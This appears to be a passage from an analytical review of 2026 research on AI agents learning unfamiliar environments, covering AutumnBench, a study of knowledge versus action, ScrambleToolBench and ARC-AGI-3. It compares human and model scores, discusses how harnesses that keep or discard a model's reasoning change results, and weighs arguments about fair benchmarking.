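The 517 human participants reached a combined score of 90.2%, which is higher than a typical person's would be. To reduce the effect of people who made little effort, Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of 20 human attempts at each task, so a pass-or-fail task counted as a full success if about a quarter of the people passed. Each model had only one attempt. The published gap therefore overstates the difference between a typical person and the models, though a typical person may still do much better.

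The researchers also ran an agent that acts at random. On average, it reached the planning goal within 1,000 steps 39.9% of the time, more often than any of the first five models. Random guessing on the hidden region succeeds 16.7% of the time. For rule changes, random actions triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time, so a script that acts at random and then names the last frame would average at least 0.80 × 0.20, or 16%. Across the three tasks, this random approach would score at least 24% overall, higher than three of the five models. It would probably take many more steps than the models did, so the comparison doesn't show that the models learned nothing. But overall scores below 30% are weak evidence that they learned much.

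Claude Opus 4.6 improved considerably on hidden regions and planning but not on rule changes, where o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher. Opus 4.6 is the newest model in the paper, so these results are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026.

A high score also takes more than knowledge of the rules. An agent with direct access to the program behind each environment scored well below people on all three types of test. It used that knowledge poorly, searching only for plans of up to ten steps and acting at random while it waited for a rule to change. So a model that fails a test may still have learned the rules.

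### Exploration and revising beliefs

Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap between people and models to differences in how they explored and revised their beliefs. People triggered an average of 92.5% of an environment's rules at least once while exploring. The models' averages ranged from 69.3% for Qwen to 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and each model tended to score higher in environments where it had triggered more rules. People also used resets more systematically, often repeating nearly the same actions with a small variation, which isolates the effect of that variation. On a scale where 1 means identical actions before and after a reset, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36.

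Claude 4 Sonnet's notes on one environment show both problems. The environment contains a blue cell that moves by itself, partly at random. Claude pressed the arrow keys and concluded that "left" moved the cell right and the other three keys moved it left. To see whether anything moved by itself, it tried a "step" command, which had no visible effect. Its notes don't record it trying the command for waiting a turn, which would have shown the cell moving. In the test recording, the cell moved when nobody had pressed a key. Claude noticed this was new, but explained the movement first as gravity, then as an oscillation, and then as a steady climb. It never wrote that the movement might be random.

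These differences are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. An environment whose rules are hard to trigger may also have harder tests. The prompt told the models to explore "efficiently", which may have made them stop early. The models also received each grid as a table of colour names, while people watched a moving picture. Researchers could give the models recordings of people's exploration and measure how much of the gap remained.

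### Right about the facts, wrong about the action

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested both what models knew and how they acted in 19,663 situations from sources including ALFWorld, τ²-bench, web navigation and coding. In each situation, a model chose the next action from a list and answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. The researchers kept the questions independent so that no answer could influence another.

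Seventeen of the 18 systems were fast ones that score the options directly without writing out reasoning. The other was GPT-6.1, a reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of situations in which each combination occurred for five of the systems.

| System | All facts right, action right | All facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
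| GPT-6.1 | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Eikos-27B | 69.1 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 4.6 |
| JEV | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Kev-9B | 41.6 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.0 |

For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred when the system had answered every factual question correctly. GPT-6.1 still chose wrongly more often when it had a fact wrong (30% of the time) than when it had all the facts right (10.5%). Most of its errors occurred with all the facts right because that was the case in 94% of situations.

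When GPT-6.1 answered correctly but then took an action that was marked wrong, that action was often among the best available. Li and colleagues calculated the consequences exactly and found that this was true of 34% of such actions in ALFWorld and 96% in TextWorld, another text game. On τ²-bench, GPT-6.1 often lost points by writing to the user again instead of making a change that the user had usually just confirmed.

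Even a truly wrong action after correct answers may mean only that the researchers didn't ask about the fact that mattered. Suppose the only question in the dentist task is whether Tuesday's booking still exists. The answer is "yes" both before and after the agent has booked Thursday, but the right next action differs. For a group of situations S with the same correct answers, Li and colleagues therefore require that

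⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all s in S

where G(s) is the set of right actions in situation s. In other words, at least one action must be right in all of them. Otherwise the answers can't determine what to do.

They then built 1,200 situations that satisfy this condition. Each has four rules in order of priority, a default action, and a log that establishes eight facts, four of which the rules use. JEV, a commercial fast system, answered the questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly. It always chose the right action when given only the facts, but did so 79.1% of the time when given the log. In 125 of its 251 errors, JEV skipped a rule with higher priority, and in 103 it acted on a true but irrelevant fact. Adding JEV's earlier answers to the log raised its accuracy to 96.8%. JEV could therefore identify the facts it needed but did not reliably combine them when choosing an action.

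Some models don't show this gap. From the log alone, Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99.1% of the time and GPT-6.1 92.8% of the time. Most of GPT-6.1's errors came from misreading the facts.

A list of facts helped less in ordinary situations. On 644 ALFWorld situations, giving JEV the facts that a planner would need raised its accuracy by only 5.3 percentage points. Giving it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or going to an appliance, raised accuracy by 16.3 points. JEV mostly identified where things were, but when asked for the next sub-goal, it was right only 66.8% of the time.

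### When the agent's own records point to the next step

After a rule change, agents can also fail to use what they know. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so they have to discover what each tool does by trying it. Each episode has five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task. Between tasks, the benchmark reassigns the names of seven tools.

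An agent can use its earlier results to find a tool whose name has changed. Suppose it needs the file reader, which used to be called A. It calls A and gets the kind of output that the network tester, formerly called B, used to give. B is a sensible name to try next because it must now belong to a different tool, while most other names have not changed. Because the seven tools exchange names in a ring, an agent that repeats this step will find the file reader with six extra calls. It does not need to know about the ring, but its record must be complete and up to date.

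Each task requires four tools, and the chance that at least one of them has moved is 1 − C(21,4)/C(28,4), or 71%. Multiplying by six gives an expected 4.25 extra actions per task.

The best agents coped with the changes but used many more actions to do so. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all five tasks in every episode, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 90%. After the first task, Sonnet used an average of 31.9 actions per task beyond the five it needed, and Gemini used 23.7. Subtracting the extra actions they used when the names stayed the same leaves 20.6 for Sonnet and 18.8 for Gemini, still more than four times the expected number of extra actions.

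In 11.0% of cases where Gemini found that a name had changed, its next three actions included trying the name that its record pointed to. Random choice among the known names would give 10.8%. Sonnet's rate was 14.1%, compared with 10.6% for random choice, so it may have used its record occasionally. A permanent table of what each tool does reduced Gemini's repeated calls from 38.2 to 24.6 per episode, but Gemini still tried the indicated name in only 12.8% of cases. More reasoning made Sonnet less likely to run out of actions but no more likely to try the name its record pointed to.

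The expected figure of 4.25 actions is somewhat unfair to the agents, because it assumes that they had identified every tool before the first change. On average, they had successfully used only 21 or 22 of the 28. They also had little reason to save actions, since using fewer didn't raise the success rate and 100 actions usually left enough for a search. When Toh and colleagues added random tool failures and a ten-step limit for parts of some tasks, Sonnet completed no episodes and Gemini completed 20%.

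### Small worlds, warnings and unspoken knowledge

One objection to these tests is that their worlds are too simple. Small grids let researchers write down every rule and grade exactly, but success on them may not predict much about success with real software. In support of AutumnBench, Warrier and colleagues report that six models ranked in nearly the same order on it as on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But generally stronger models would tend to do better on both, so this is not good evidence of a shared ability to learn how an environment works. The correlation for the rule-change tests alone was only 0.26. ScrambleToolBench is artificial in another way, because a real update seldom makes tools exchange names in a ring.

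A test can also prompt an agent to track things it would otherwise ignore. Agents in AutumnBench know before they explore that they will be tested, and in one type of test they also know that a rule will change. Opus 5 had no such warning in the clinic trial. A good AutumnBench score would therefore show that an agent can detect a change, but not that it would look for one during ordinary work.

The other two studies are less open to this objection. Li and colleagues kept the factual questions separate from the choice of action. Showing models the questions, without answers, before they chose raised the accuracy of most fast systems by only 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Toh and colleagues asked no factual questions and relied on the tools that the agents called.

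Agents can also act well despite giving wrong answers. The six most accurate systems in the study by Li and colleagues still chose a right action in 62% to 70% of situations where they got a fact wrong. In 300 coding situations, JEV always chose the right action but answered the factual questions correctly only 85.2% of the time. Some of those facts may not have mattered for the action. An agent may also use information that it can't report, as the taxi network did with its map. A wrong answer is more informative when the right action depends on the fact in question, as in the 1,200 constructed situations.

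## ARC-AGI-3: unknown games and the effect of the agent's memory

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a collection of puzzle games with no stated rules or goals. Agents get almost no information about the task, whereas in AutumnBench they are told what type of test will follow their exploration. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% at launch to 100% in November. Part of that rise came from better models, and the rest came from harnesses that stopped deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

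### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes the format. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. The standard prompt says only that the agent is playing a game and should win. The agent has to find out which shapes it controls, what its actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Nothing in the game changes until the agent acts.

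Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it, not that a typical person solves them all.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are easier, and the hidden ones use different mechanics by design.

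### A score that counts actions

The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, roughly the median among the testers who completed the level. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a, its score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An unfinished level scores 0. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so finishing early levels quickly can't make up for missing the last one. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

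Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each. An agent takes 20, 20, 25 and 40 actions on the first four and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.64, 0.25 and 0, and its score for the game is

(1×1 + 2×1 + 3×0.64 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) / 15 = 39.5%

The agent completed 80% of the levels but scored about half that. The score also doesn't distinguish a slow agent from one that got stuck. In a five-level game, an agent would score about 67% if it finished every level with 22% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on the first four levels but didn't finish the last.

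To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the median number of human actions on a level. The agent loses at most 4% of that level's maximum score, since (1/5)² is 0.04.

### Shortcuts that the design removes and leaves

Agents can't memorise the layouts because the games are hidden, and general knowledge is much less useful because the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. An agent can infer little from the list of permitted actions, unlike the menu in ALFWorld, because a click can go to any of 4,096 cells. The game determines whether a level is complete, so no grader has to interpret the agent's closing message. Random play is also nearly useless after the easy opening levels, because the foundation's threshold for the other levels was that a random player should solve them no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

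These protections don't apply to the public games. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying people's moves. Like the fixed search order in ALFWorld, the program shows how little is required, in this case for a perfect score on the public games.

Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. Developers could generate thousands of lookalikes and train a model on them, so that even a hidden game would resemble its training data. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour names for the numbers in the grid, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colours. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games differ more from its public ones than in the earlier benchmarks, but outsiders can't inspect a commercial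 model's training data to check for similar games.

People can also build their knowledge of the games into the harness. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness while working with a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another, the model scored 0.0% with and without it. For this reason, the official leaderboard started with a minimal harness and no tools. Opus 4.6 led at launch with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%.

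### How deleted reasoning looks like poor tracking

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, far above the launch scores but surprisingly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and insights behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

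A picture of 4,096 cells takes up at least 4,096 characters, so under that limit the history can hold no more than about 42 pictures. A person may need 50 actions for a single late level, so an agent could lose the record of its first experiments on that level before finishing it.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, an agent calculates each new belief from the previous one. A harness that deletes the agent's reasoning therefore deletes the belief it needs for the next update. The agent can rebuild that belief from a complete log, but it has to go through the whole log again at every step. Over 50 steps, that takes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 updates instead of 50. If the log is also incomplete, the agent cannot recover the missing evidence by reasoning.

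The picture shows most of the current state at every step, so the agent mainly loses its conclusions about the rules. Suppose it touches a white cross, sees its piece rotate and infers that each touch rotates the piece a quarter turn. At the next step, it has only the two pictures and a record that it moved right. It may not draw the same conclusion again, and may use an action to repeat the experiment. To an observer, the agent would seem not to learn from what happens, even if the model had understood it a moment before.

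OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning between actions. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. With both settings on, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and its output fell to a sixth, but this doesn't show how much each setting contributed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%, still higher than Sol, so memory was not the model's only problem.

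The title of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* refers to OpenAI's score of 38.3% for Sol and the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. Comparing these scores is unsound because Sol's is for the public games, while the score for Opus 5 appears to be for the semi-private ones. With the same official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

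### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it on the semi-private games with both the standard harness and a "provider adapter". According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapter retains the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table shows the scores at four levels of reasoning effort and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

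| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Reasoning effort strongly affected scores with the standard harness but barely affected them with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". This may be because much of the extra reasoning with the standard harness goes into reconstructing earlier conclusions. However, the adapter scores are also so close to 100% that more reasoning could raise them only slightly.

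Constantin's title understates the model's contribution. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but as Constantin points out, those scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both models, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. Nobody has published Sol's score on the semi-private games with the adapter, so we can't tell how much the model contributes under good conditions.

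By December, several companies had models scoring close to the maximum. In the table below, the best scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the later standard-harness scores are from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results the foundation released on December 4.

| Model | Release | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
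| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which model leads. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it slightly when each model's best score is compared. Smaller models remain far behind. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

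### Which harness gives the fairer score?

The foundation argues for a common harness so that every model faces the same conditions and scores do not measure how much human ingenuity went into the software. The Duke harness's failure on the second game supports this argument.

OpenAI argues that nobody uses its models the way the standard harness does. It trains them to keep their reasoning, and its products retain it, so a test that deletes the reasoning puts the model in unfamiliar conditions and measures something customers never encounter. Using the same software for every model also doesn't guarantee equal conditions. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the foundation tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

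François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, accepted part of this argument. In the reply quoted by The Decoder, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the settings and the cost are reported. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

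The adapter score is better evidence than the standard score of whether an agent can learn an unknown world. The adapter mostly gives the model back its own earlier thinking, whereas the Concord software kept agents' copies of files up to date for them. The standard score measures something narrower, which is whether a model writes down what it will need later. That skill matters when an agent has to hand work over to a colleague or a new session, and Fable 5.2 seems to be better at it than GPT-6.2 Astra.

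### Perfect scores on the public games

Other developers built larger systems around existing models. NVIDIA (2026) connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up programs for graphics processors. AVO has persistent memory, tools, and a supervisor that can intervene when progress stalls. It completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%, compared with a "model baseline" of 30%.

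The gain is probably smaller than 70 points, because AVO seems to have been scored on an easier set of games than the baseline. The baseline matches the foundation's official score for Opus 5, and the official leaderboard excludes the public games. AVO also differs from the baseline in memory, tools and supervision, so the result can't show which of them mattered. However, NVIDIA changed only the tools and the evaluation when adapting AVO to this task, which makes it less likely that the system depends on tricks specific to these games.

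*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes *Schema*, a harness from July that has the model write its picture of each game's mechanism as a program. The model tests the program against everything observed so far and uses it to plan. When a prediction fails, the agent can detect a wrong rule before taking many actions based on it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4%. The researchers reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model or more reasoning and counted the higher score. This raises the results somewhat, but it can't explain most of the difference between Sol's 95.4% and the 13.3% it scored with the official harness.

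Results on public games are still a poor substitute for results on hidden ones. ARC Prize reports that one prize winner in its 2026 competition found that local tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a smaller system, based on an open model, that scored 75.6% on the competition's leaderboard while running on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent stores confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which survive when the model's context fills up. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices, not to the files alone. Because the system was built for the benchmark, its score is weaker evidence of how it would handle other unfamiliar tasks.

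### What near-perfect scores leave untested

Near-perfect scores on the semi-private games are strong evidence that the best agents can learn unfamiliar rules by experiment, work out a goal and plan with what they have learned, because random play and replayed moves would fail there and long blind searches would score badly. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it wrote the rules of a game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state. With the standard harness, the model keeps nearly nothing of its earlier thinking except such notes, so its 62.7% score must depend partly on them.

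The games test state tracking much less severely. Every action returns a new picture of the whole grid, so an agent never has to decide whether to look again. The latest picture also stays accurate while the agent thinks, because the grid doesn't change between actions. The mechanics are deterministic, so an agent doesn't have to tell an action that failed by chance from one that never works. In the clinic trial, Claude Opus 5 went wrong because it didn't reopen a page that had changed, a mistake an agent can't make in ARC-AGI-3.

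Whether an agent experiments also depends on what it expects. In an unfamiliar game with no instructions, it has every reason to experiment. In a familiar workflow, such as rebooking an appointment, it has a routine that has nearly always worked and no hint that anything is different. The altered terminal tasks tested whether agents would abandon such a routine. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, because agents have no established routine for its games.

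Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the standard ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 55 points. On the desktop workflows of OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 65.7% to 72.6%. The gains are not directly comparable, because the scales differ and Sol already did fairly well on the desktop tasks. But a model's success in learning new games evidently does not reliably predict how much it will improve at office work.

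According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. A smaller change to the present games would test the missing ability more directly. Halfway through a level the agent has already mastered, one key could start doing something else, or an object could move while part of the grid is covered and the agent must use an action to look. Agents would first play many levels without such changes, so that they had a reason to stop checking.
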